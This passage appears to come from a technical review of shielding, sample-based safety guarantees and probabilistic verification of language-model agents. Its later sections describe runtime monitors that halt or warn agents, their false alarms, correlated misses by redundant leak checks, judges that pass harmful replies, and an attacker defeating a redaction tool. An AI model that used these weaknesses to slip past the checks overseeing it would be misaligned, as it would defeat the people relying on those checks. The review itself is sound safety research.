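A shield that permits no risk often lowers the agent's reward. In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone delivers a package while wind sometimes pushes it off course. With a risk limit of 0 over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and got a lower reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone, which took the narrowest route. It also learned faster and got a higher reward than the unshielded drone, because the shield kept it from spending time on routes that were too risky.

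Heck and colleagues measured how often different shields allow an agent's chosen actions. To keep risk over the whole run within a limit, they started with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then added other choices from a record of the agent's behaviour, one at a time, as long as the worst-case risk stayed within the limit. The table compares this method with two older kinds of shield, using agents trained to ignore safety. Each cell gives the share of actions allowed and the resulting probability of harm.

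| Task | Limit | Risk without shield | Safest actions only | Limit per action | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2%, risk 0 | 2%, risk 0 | 20%, risk 0.100 |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77%, risk 0 | 100%, risk 0.479 | 85%, risk 0.050 |
| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21%, risk 0 | 100%, risk 0.240 | 66%, risk 0.200 |
| Larger drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16%, risk 0 | 92%, risk 0.139 | 74%, risk 0.200 |

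On two of the tasks, the per-action shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the corridor, it was as strict as the shield that allowed only the safest actions. It did best on the larger drone task, where it allowed more actions than the per-run shield at a lower risk. An engineer could not have relied on this in advance. The models in these tests were small, with 15 to 87,000 states.

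Uncertainty about the probabilities can also make a shield too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues studied agents that know which transitions are possible but have to learn how probable they are. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data and becomes less strict as the agent gathers more. In one task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it:

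| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Built from learned probabilities | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The agent had to give up some reward to avoid crashes, but more than half of the loss came from not knowing the probabilities. A strict shield can make this problem permanent by stopping the agent from trying safe actions and learning that they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. This helps the agent learn but exposes it to the risks that the shield is meant to prevent. At the doorway, a robot exploring this way would go fast on 2.5% of its steps even with "fast" blocked.

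### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a shield may well be unsafe without it. Suppose the doorway robot keeps choosing "fast" and its post-shield makes it go slowly each time. If the learning algorithm credits the result to "fast", the robot learns that "fast" is a good choice. Without the shield, it would then collide with probability 1/91. The engineer can penalise blocked choices, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

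A pre-shield can leave the robot just as unprepared, because the robot never tries the blocked action. Suppose the learning algorithm starts every action at a value of 0, and the robot loses one point per step. During training, the value of "slow" falls to about −10, while "fast", which the shield blocks, stays at 0. If the engineer removes the shield, the robot goes fast at once. The agents trained by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues depend on the shield even more directly, because their policies use the remaining budget as an input.

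Keeping the shield on takes little computation. On a single processor core, the slowest of Heck and colleagues' shields handled about 700 decisions a second. The shield's guarantee doesn't cover the policy once the shield is removed, but an engineer can freeze the policy and check it on its own.

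## Guarantees when the probabilities are estimated from data

Checking a frozen policy still requires the transition probabilities. So far we have assumed that a fast move at the doorway ends in a collision with probability 0.01. An engineer with a real robot would have to estimate this number by having the robot make many fast moves and counting the collisions. These counts can't determine the probability exactly, so a guarantee based on them has to hold for every value that is plausible given the data.

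### The rule of three

Suppose the robot makes 300 slow moves without a collision. The collision probability of a slow move may still be above zero. If it were 0.01, the chance of 300 collision-free moves would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the engineer can rule out values above about 0.01 with 95% confidence. In general, n tries without a failure rule out failure probabilities above about 3/n at the same confidence level. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

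A 1% bound on the probability of collision per move is a weak guarantee for a slow robot, which needs about ten moves to get through. If each slow move gets the robot through with probability 0.1 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01, the robot eventually collides with probability 0.01/0.11, or 9%. On this evidence, always going slowly could be eight times as risky as always going fast was in the original model. To lower the bound on the probability of eventual collision to 1.1%, the engineer would need about 2,700 slow moves without a collision.

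The engineer needs none of this data if the robot's design rules out collisions at low speed. Researchers call a system a *grey box* if the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are, and a *black box* if the engineer knows neither. In a finite grey box, the engineer can check sure and almost-sure guarantees without samples, because they depend only on which transitions are possible.

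### An interval for every transition

Suppose the engineer knows that slow moves are harmless and tests 1,000 fast ones. The robot gets through on 900 of them, collides on 10 and is still waiting after 90. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the usual way to turn such counts into a guarantee:

1. Divide the permitted chance of error among the transitions. With 5% for three transitions, each gets about 1.7%.
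2. Compute an interval for each transition probability.
3. Check the interval MDP that results, using the worst values in the intervals.

For the second step, the engineer can use the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which excludes any probability that would make a count as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. The interval's upper end for the collision probability is about 0.02, twice the observed rate. If the probability of getting through stays at 0.9, the worst-case risk satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.08x, which gives 0.0217. This raises the bound on the risk from 1.1% to 2.2%. Letting the probability of getting through vary within its own interval raises the bound to 2.3%.

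An interval MDP is the simplest kind of *robust MDP*, in which each action has a set of possible outcome distributions. The check uses the worst distribution for each action separately, so it can overestimate the risk when several actions depend on the same unknown. Suppose a robot passes through two doorways, and at each one it drifts left with the same unknown probability, between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise drifts right. Drifting left causes a collision at the first doorway, and drifting right causes one at the second. The probability of at least one collision is at most 0.76. An interval MDP gives 0.84, because it allows a 0.6 chance of drifting left at the first doorway and right at the second. A parametric model with one shared unknown would avoid this overestimate.

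### Narrower intervals from the same data

Many earlier methods computed their intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed rate, except with probability δ. This margin is the same for rare events as for common ones, although counts of rare events vary much less. For 300 collision-free moves and δ = 0.05, it gives an upper limit of 7.8%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 1.2%, slightly above the rule of three's 1% because the interval also guards against overestimates.

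Large models need more data because each transition gets a smaller share of the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 transitions, the engineer needs nearly 1,000 clean tries of each action concerned, instead of 300, to establish the same 1% limit. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore look for transitions that don't need their own estimate. An action with one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one. The probabilities inside an end component don't matter for reaching a goal, since the agent can get from any state in it to any other with probability 1.

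On nine benchmark questions, these savings and better intervals reduced the number of samples needed to match the older method's precision by a factor of 2 to 134. The largest reduction was from 61,140 samples to 455. But that precision was sometimes very poor. For one question about a wireless network, the older method used 2.5 million samples and still produced an interval 0.91 wide, which is almost uninformative because a probability can only range from 0 to 1. The improved method matched this precision with 179,046 samples.

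### Reading the two probabilities

A result such as "the risk is at most 0.022, with 95% confidence" is a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"). The 0.022 is an upper limit on the robot's risk. The 95% describes the sampling, and means that if many engineers each collected their own data and followed the same procedure, at least 95% of them would get a true limit. Because the two numbers measure different things, multiplying them together is a mistake.

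The limit on risk and the confidence both matter when deciding whether to deploy the robot. Suppose an engineer deploys it only if the upper limit is 0.022 or less. If the true risk is at most 0.022, a deployed robot collides with at most that probability. If the true risk is higher, the engineer deploys the robot at most 5% of the time. In either case, the probability that the engineer deploys the robot and it then collides at the doorway is at most 5%. Raising the confidence would lower this 5% bound, but tightening the limit on risk would not. Raising the confidence also takes fairly few extra tries. For the 1% limit, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes about 690 clean tries instead of 300.

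### Stopping when the interval looks good

Engineers usually collect some data, compute a confidence interval, and collect more data if the interval is too wide. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this breaks the guarantee. A 95% interval is reliable at a sample size chosen beforehand, but each additional interval computed as data comes in is another chance of error. They prove that, for the usual kinds of interval, if this continues forever, it can be certain that at least one interval will miss the true value.

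They found this mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods, including those in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) and *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023). The exception was the method in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), which gives each look a smaller share of the permitted error than the one before, but its original code had a bug and didn't divide the error properly.

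Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with one coin for each candidate collision probability q and bets on every move at odds that would be fair if q were correct. If q is correct, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one coin and, by the argument behind supermartingale certificates, the chance that the actual wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 1/20. An engineer can therefore reject q as soon as the wealth reaches 20 coins, however many moves that takes, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true value.

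Being able to stop at any time makes the upper limit looser. With one of the betting rules they tested, 300 collision-free moves give an upper limit of 2.9% on the probability of a collision, instead of 1%. But the method uses data much more efficiently than dividing the allowed error among separate looks at the data. Their best version, which tests the expected value of an action directly instead of estimating each transition probability, needed far fewer samples than a corrected version of the 2019 method. Each result below has 90% confidence.

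| Model | States | Permitted error | Samples, Ashok and colleagues | Samples, Kueffner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers sharing a network cable | 1,038 | 0.1 | 389,700 | 21,300 |
| Evasion on a grid | 613 | 0.2 | 10,007,300 | 317,300 |
| Artificial model with many end components | 62 | 0.05 | 1,940,700 | 400,600 |
| FireWire protocol with a deadline | 14,824 | 0.05 | None within 2 minutes | 139,300 |

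The reported saving averages 50-fold across all the models. But on the grid, over 300,000 samples still left a possible error of 0.2, which is too large to support a claim that a risk is below 0.001.

### What no finite sample can establish

For claims without a deadline, even unlimited time may not help. For example, a robot may face a locked door with two buttons. Each press of the first opens the door with probability p, and each press of the second jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The robot doesn't know which button is which, but it can practise on identical doors. Repeatedly pressing the first button eventually opens the door with probability 1, while pressing only the second never opens it.

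If N practice presses all do nothing, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, the robot can only guess. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, used a pair of MDPs like this to prove that an algorithm with at most a δ chance of choosing badly needs

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for every door.

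They extended the argument to every LTL formula that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps, including "never collide" and "eventually get through". For these formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a finite number of samples. They also ran existing algorithms on the two-button problem and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

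Over unlimited time, even a collision probability of 10⁻¹² per move makes a collision almost sure, and no finite set of observations can distinguish that probability from zero. Samples can still show that a system is dangerous, because the collision rate within the observed period gives a lower bound on the rate over all time.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

**A minimum transition probability.** Suppose the engineer knows that every possible outcome of a move has probability at least 0.01. Then 300 slow moves without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that slow moves can't cause one. The bound on the slow robot's risk falls from 9% to 0 with no new data. Ashok and colleagues used this assumption in the first practical method for MDPs. Earlier methods could take longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states. Agarwal and colleagues used the same assumption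 for long-run averages.

For a physical robot, however, the assumption is hard to justify, because it implies that collisions are either impossible or fairly common. A robot whose real collision risk is one in 100,000 would violate the assumption but very probably pass the test. A lower minimum is more cautious but requires more data, and in the worst case the amount grows extremely fast. Perez and colleagues use the minimum to bound how long a run must be before it reliably shows its long-run behaviour. For ten states, a minimum of 0.1 and a 5% error, their bound is about 7 × 10¹¹ steps. Their algorithm takes this length as an input, so anyone who knows a better value can use it instead of the bound.

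An algorithm can also guess the minimum. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, halve the guess, the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure at every stage. The guess eventually drops below the true minimum. Because the chances of failure have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every policy after some stage is optimal. The engineer can't tell when that stage has arrived, so this guarantee can't justify approving a particular policy.

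A deadline limits how much an unseen outcome can add to the risk. If a run lasts at most 100 moves, an unseen outcome with probability 10⁻⁶ per move adds at most 0.0001, so the engineer can ignore it. Yang and colleagues proved that formulas are learnable without knowledge of the environment if they can be decided in a fixed number of steps. For a frozen policy, the engineer doesn't need a model. If 300 complete runs contain no collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the risk per run. The guarantee ends at the deadline, so a longer mission needs longer test runs or an allowance for accumulated risk.

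Under a discounted objective, events in the distant future hardly matter, so a finite sample is enough. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) builds discounting into the logic for this reason. But the policy with the best discounted score may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. In the doorway example, suppose getting through at step k scores γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, always going fast scores 0.978 and always going slowly scores 0.908, so the agent learns to go fast, even though going slowly is safer and gets through with probability 1. Going slowly scores higher only if γ is above about 0.9988. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no translation of goal-reaching into discounted rewards preserves the best policy in every case.

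### When the policy changes

Tests of complete runs apply only to the policy that produced them. If the robot goes slowly for 300 runs and then learns to go fast, those runs contain no information about fast moves. Counts for individual transitions can be reused when the policy changes. The 2.2% bound came from the outcomes of fast moves, so it still holds after the robot learns a new policy. For an agent that keeps learning, this is the main reason to estimate a model, although estimating one usually takes many more samples than testing a single policy.

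Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, carry a bound from one policy to another without a model. They start with a policy that chooses its actions at random and measure how often it fails. A new policy may then make any action at most α times as likely as the old policy did. Over T steps, this makes any particular path at most αᵀ times as likely, so

new risk ≤ αᵀ × old risk.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the original policy gave an upper limit of 0.009 on its failure probability, with a one-in-ten-million chance of error. The robot was then trained to reach the goal faster, and its policy was adjusted at every step to respect the limit α, so the bound applied during training as well as afterwards.

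The bound grows very quickly with α. At α = 1.12 it was 0.1, though the new policy reached the goal only about 2% sooner. At about α = 1.25 it reached 1 and so guaranteed nothing. Over the same range, 1,000 fresh test runs of each new policy gave an upper limit of about 0.025. Retesting was far more informative than extrapolating, but it meant running each new policy before having a useful bound on its risk.

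The doorway example shows why the extrapolated bound is loose. Suppose the old policy goes fast with probability 0.1 at each step and the new one with probability 0.2. Over ten steps, the real collision risk rises from 0.0048 to 0.0073. The formula multiplies the old risk by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, as though every step of every dangerous path had become twice as likely. It also gives no bound for an action that the old policy never took.

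### When the data come from somewhere else

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the transition probabilities are the same in the tests and in later use. Cloete and colleagues extend their formula to changes in the environment, where α is the largest factor by which any outcome's probability can increase. Worn wheels triple the chance of a collision on a fast move, so α would have to be 3. Over ten steps, the bound would then grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, while the real risk only triples. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

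Even in an unchanged environment, training may cover the wrong states. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) attribute loose bounds partly to biased exploration and to differences between training and deployment. They computed a cautious and a generous estimate of the safe region, then gave the agent extra training in states where the two disagreed. Before the extra training, the probability of a violation was bounded between 0.11 and 0.41 for the simulated walking robot Ant, and between 0.21 and 0.48 for a cart balancing a pole. Afterward, the bounds were 0.09 and 0.18 for Ant, and 0.10 and 0.15 for the cart. Both upper bounds still allow a violation in more than one run in ten.

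No calculation can bound the risk in conditions that are missing from the data. Suppose the engineer makes 300 collision-free test runs on dry floors, and a fifth of the robot's later runs are on wet floors. The tests bound the risk on dry floors at 1% but put no bound on the risk on wet floors, so the overall risk could be as high as 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1, or about 21%. More tests on dry floors could lower this bound only to 20%. To lower it further, the engineer has to test the robot on wet floors or keep it off them.

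## Tests on language models and the agents built on them

Nobody can list in advance everything people will type to a language model, whereas an engineer can limit the conditions a robot faces, for example by keeping it off wet floors. The model's next word can depend on all the text so far, so each distinct text is a separate state. *AgentAssay* (2026) presents a tool for testing whether an agent still behaves properly after an update. The tool uses sampled runs because PRISM would need an explicit model of a state space that is effectively infinite. Researchers who apply model checking have made the problem finite by following only the most likely words, by letting a language model act in a small simulated world, or by reducing an agent's behaviour to a few yes-or-no facts.

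### Checking what a model will write

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a program draws one according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. This is a Markov chain whose states are texts. Since each text leads only to longer ones, the chain is a tree, and it grows too fast to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 3 × 10²³ possible continuations of five tokens.

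Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, prune the tree. At each text, their tool keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k of them. It sends the remaining probability to a dead end. It stops after a set number of tokens, and Storm checks the chain. The user must also supply a program that gives each text a number, such as a sentiment score, for PCTL formulas to refer to.

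They based the pruning on a measurement. Over 153 prompts, the three likeliest tokens had more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models, though Llama's probability was more spread out. Some of their results were:

| Prompt | Model | α | k | Tokens | States | Time | Property | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 13 hours | Text leans male | 0.0365 |
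| "The player won because" | Llama-2-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 9 hours | Text leans male | 0.0003 |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 2 minutes | Text closely matches the novel | 0.33 |
| "Our story" | Llama-2-7B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 31 minutes | Text stays easy to read | 0.0000 |

These probabilities are exact for the pruned tree but only lower bounds for the language model, because the dead ends count as texts without the property. With α = 0.8, the tree may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability after five tokens, and even less if the limit of 15 tokens applies first. Even if that limit never applied, Mistral's true probability of writing a text that leans male could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.7. In the last row, the tree may keep only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so the zero is almost uninformative. The tool could add up the probability in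 the dead ends and report an upper bound too, as partial exploration does.

A safety claim depends on the upper bound, since harmful text is often improbable. Gross and colleagues compared two levels of pruning for Gemma-2B over two tokens. Raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the tree from 499 states to 9,637 and the probability of a male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005, so the stricter pruning had missed about a fifth of that probability. It could miss every case of a rarer event, and the tool would then return zero. The true probability of any text the model could write is above zero, because ordinary sampling gives every token some probability.

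Pruning introduces no error if the deployed program prunes in the same way. Many programs discard unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest before drawing one. A tree with the same cut-offs and rescaled probabilities would describe such a program exactly. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling but kept the model's original probabilities.

Even an exact answer applies to only one prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock" considerably changed the probability of a male-leaning text. Five tokens is also very little text, and checking a paragraph would require pruning so heavily that almost all the probability would go to dead ends.

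### A language model as the policy

The difficulty is much smaller if the language model only has to choose among a few actions. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC, the tool that follows a trained network through an MDP, to language models used in this way. For each state, the tool writes a description in English, prompts the language model for an action and extracts the action from the reply. The rest of the method is unchanged.

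They tested five small open models on three tasks written for PRISM and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of failure.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
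| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's chain on the ice had only 4 states, too few to include a route to the goal, so its zero only looks like the best result in the table. A walker that always pushes against the top edge of the map produces exactly those 4 states and 10 transitions. This is the useless safe policy described earlier, and a second query for the probability of reaching the goal would have revealed it.

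All five models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method would work for a stronger model, though perhaps slowly. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it took over four hours on the frozen lake, even though the chain for that task had only 17 states.

Storm here checks the combination of the prompt, the language model and the program that reads the reply. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 twice gave no valid action. The tool uses a default action in such cases, so part of the checked behaviour may not come from the model. Rewording the prompt would create a different policy, which would need its own check.

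The word "memoryless" in the title refers to a serious restriction. The model receives only the current state at each step, while most agents in use receive a record of what they have done and read. To check such an agent, the engineer would have to include that record in the state, and the number of states would grow as quickly as the number of observation histories in a POMDP.

The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose a model at the doorway answers "slow" 90% of the time and "fast" 10%. With most seeds, the tool would record "slow" and report a collision probability of 0. If the deployed model draws a new answer at every attempt, the true probability is about 0.0055. The tool would have needed the models' token probabilities to weight the two answers, but the program that ran the models did not give access to them.

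### Learning a chain from an agent's behaviour

No PRISM model exists for an agent that works in somebody's home. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) learns one from records of the agent's runs. An expert first chooses a few facts that matter for safety. For the rule "don't leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on", these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of true and false values is a state, so three facts give at most eight states. The program then estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the records. In one learned chain, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on with probability 31/184, or about 0.17.

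While the agent works, a monitor identifies the current state and looks up the probability, computed by PRISM from the chain, that the agent will stay safe from there. If the probability is below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds when the results are stored in advance.

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

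| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halts below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halts below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but the agent completed 82% fewer tasks. Warning the agent was the better compromise because it prevented 65% of the unsafe outcomes and kept 80% of the completed tasks, presumably because a warned agent could change its plan and carry on.

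The false-alarm measurements come from a different system, a simulated self-driving car whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In each of seven scenarios that ended in a violation, the monitor gave a warning beforehand. With a threshold of 0.7, the earliest warning came 39 seconds before the violation, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, so the monitor did no better than one that always sounded the alarm. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

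ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee for the probability computed from the learned chain if there are enough recorded runs. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculated that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for the car and 530 to 100,000 for the household agent. They used 30 for each scenario or task, and say they were testing whether the warnings were useful, not certifying the chains. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any of the results above. Even if it did, an error of 0.1 would be far too large to support a claim that a probability is at most 0.001.

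So few runs can also make the monitor too sensitive. For the household agent, the program adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unseen transitions don't get probability zero. Suppose the agent has been in some state three times and taken the same safe transition each time, but three other transitions are possible and one of them is unsafe. The unsafe transition then gets a probability of 1/7. The chance of staying safe is at most 0.86, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would halt the agent even though it had never done anything unsafe.

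A poor choice of facts causes errors that more runs would not fix. In the stove example, an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago, so the monitor gives both the same risk, although only the second is about to break the rule. The expert could add more time bands, but that would require more states and more data. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that each step of a language-model agent depends on the earlier text, so the steps of a run aren't the independent samples that standard PAC theory assumes.

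Wang and Wei recorded the runs before deployment, without the monitor, so the chain has no data on how an agent behaves after an alarm, when the monitor has added a warning to its prompt. Because the warning may change the agent's behavior, the measured drop from 40.6% to 14.1% is better evidence about warned agents than any probability computed from the chain.

AgentGuard, another monitor from 2025, keeps learning from data while the agent runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it builds an MDP of the agent's behaviour and repeatedly checks the model's quantitative properties. Such a model can track changes in that behaviour. However, each update is another look at the data, so AgentGuard would need confidence sequences instead of ordinary confidence intervals.

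### When errors go together

Developers often put several imperfect checks around an agent and multiply their failure rates. Suppose two programs inspect every outgoing email, and each misses 5% of leaks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of leaks, or 25 in 10,000. If they miss exactly the same leaks, 5% get through, or 500 in 10,000.

Testing each program separately can't distinguish these cases, because each program fails 5% of the time in both. The engineer has to run them on the same leaks and count how often both fail. Without that test, the engineer can only guarantee that both fail at most 5% of the time, which is the same guarantee one program gives.

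*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of dependent errors, in which an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool misses a name the first time, it will miss it again, so the probability of failure stays at p instead of falling to p². The paper's method, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, bounds the probability of a policy breach without assuming that errors are independent. A monitor intercepts each command before the agent runs it, works out how sensitive data could have reached the files involved, and calculates the highest probability of a breach consistent with the individual error rates.

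In one of their examples, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result to an outside company. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, data from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

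Without the independence assumption, the probability that data from A survives redaction can be as high as 0.1, since every redaction failure may happen when the file is sensitive. The two sources may also never leak together, so there is no overlap to subtract, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it would release the file under the first calculation but block it under the second.

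An exact calculation needs an unknown for every combination of facts, about a billion for 30 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that this can raise the bound but never lower it. They tested the method on small cases from two collections of agent runs, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every action whose worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. A simulation that assumed independence missed up to 40% of the actions it should have blocked. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case on average.

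These tests show that the shortcut is accurate, but they don't measure how many leaks it would prevent, because the researchers generated the error rates at random and compared each decision with the exact worst case rather than with actual leaks. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, so the 0.1 figure would no longer hold if an attacker learned how to disguise a name from the redaction tool.

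On long runs the bound can become useless. If an agent merges 20 files, each sensitive with probability 0.05, the bound is 100%, while assuming the errors are independent would give 64%. If anyone knows how the errors are related, the engineer can lower the bound by supplying that information.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When the researchers specified that sensitive files tend to occur together, the simulation overestimated the chance that at least one was sensitive. With a limit of 20%, 39% of the actions it blocked were within the limit. Bensalem and colleagues describe a robot design that is safer when failures coincide than when they are independent. Three layers check that the plan is permitted, that the surroundings are suitable and that the robot's movements are safe, and the system is safe only if all three succeed. When each layer succeeds with probability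 0.95, the system is safe with probability 0.857 if failures are independent, 0.95 if they always coincide and 0.85 if they never do.

Shared errors thus ruin a backup check but do no harm to a chain in which every step must succeed. Such errors are likely in practice. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on one language model may all fail on the same input, and that using different models may not fully solve this, because leading models share much of their training data.

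### "Almost surely safe" replies

The works discussed so far in this section estimate or bound a risk. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to remove it with a *safety budget*. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted every run to stay within a limit on total cost, not just the average run. They made the remaining budget part of the state. If z is the budget, l the safety cost of the latest step and γ the discount factor, the next budget is

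z′ = (z − l) / γ.

The agent receives an infinite penalty once its budget falls below zero. Any policy with a finite expected penalty therefore overspends with probability 0, since any positive probability of overspending would make the expectation infinite. The budget in shielding limits the probability of harm before the random events happen, whereas this budget is reduced by the cost each run actually incurs.

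Sootla and colleagues built the budget into the environment so that existing learning algorithms work without modification. A computer can't train an agent with infinite penalties, so they used a large finite one. A finite penalty can be worth risking, as the 500-point penalty was at the doorway, so the guarantee becomes approximate. The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from exceeding the budget while it is still learning. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget during training to reduce these violations.

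Ji and colleagues apply the idea to a language model without retraining it. The state consists of the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. As the model writes, their program, InferenceGuard, evaluates possible continuations and gives priority to those that answer well and stay within the budget. With a budget of 1 and no discounting, a reply that has already used 0.7 can't continue with a sentence that would use another 0.5.

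Their theorem concerns probability 1, but they explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is closer to the limit-sure grade. The probability is only over the tokens the model might produce in reply to a given prompt, since adding a token to the text is deterministic. The theorem doesn't cover the judge's mistakes or anything that happens after somebody acts on the reply.

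"Safe" means that the total cost stays within the budget, and in the experiments other language models act as judges and assign the cost. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and the judge passes one harmful reply in 20 but never rejects a harmless one. If a program draws replies until the judge passes one, about one in 180 of the replies it returns will be harmful, even though the judge passed them all. A program that searches for high-scoring replies could return harmful ones more often, if the harmful replies that the judge passes also score well on the task.

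With InferenceGuard, 91.04% of replies were safe on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% were safe on Beaver-7B-v3, which had such training. A rate of 91.04% is not almost-sure safety in any sense. The theorem describes a policy with finite expected cost under an infinite penalty, while InferenceGuard searches a limited number of continuations, in some versions using a small network that predicts the cost of the finished reply. The 100% is a good result, but by the rule of three, even 1,000 replies without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%.

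### How rare probabilistic specifications are

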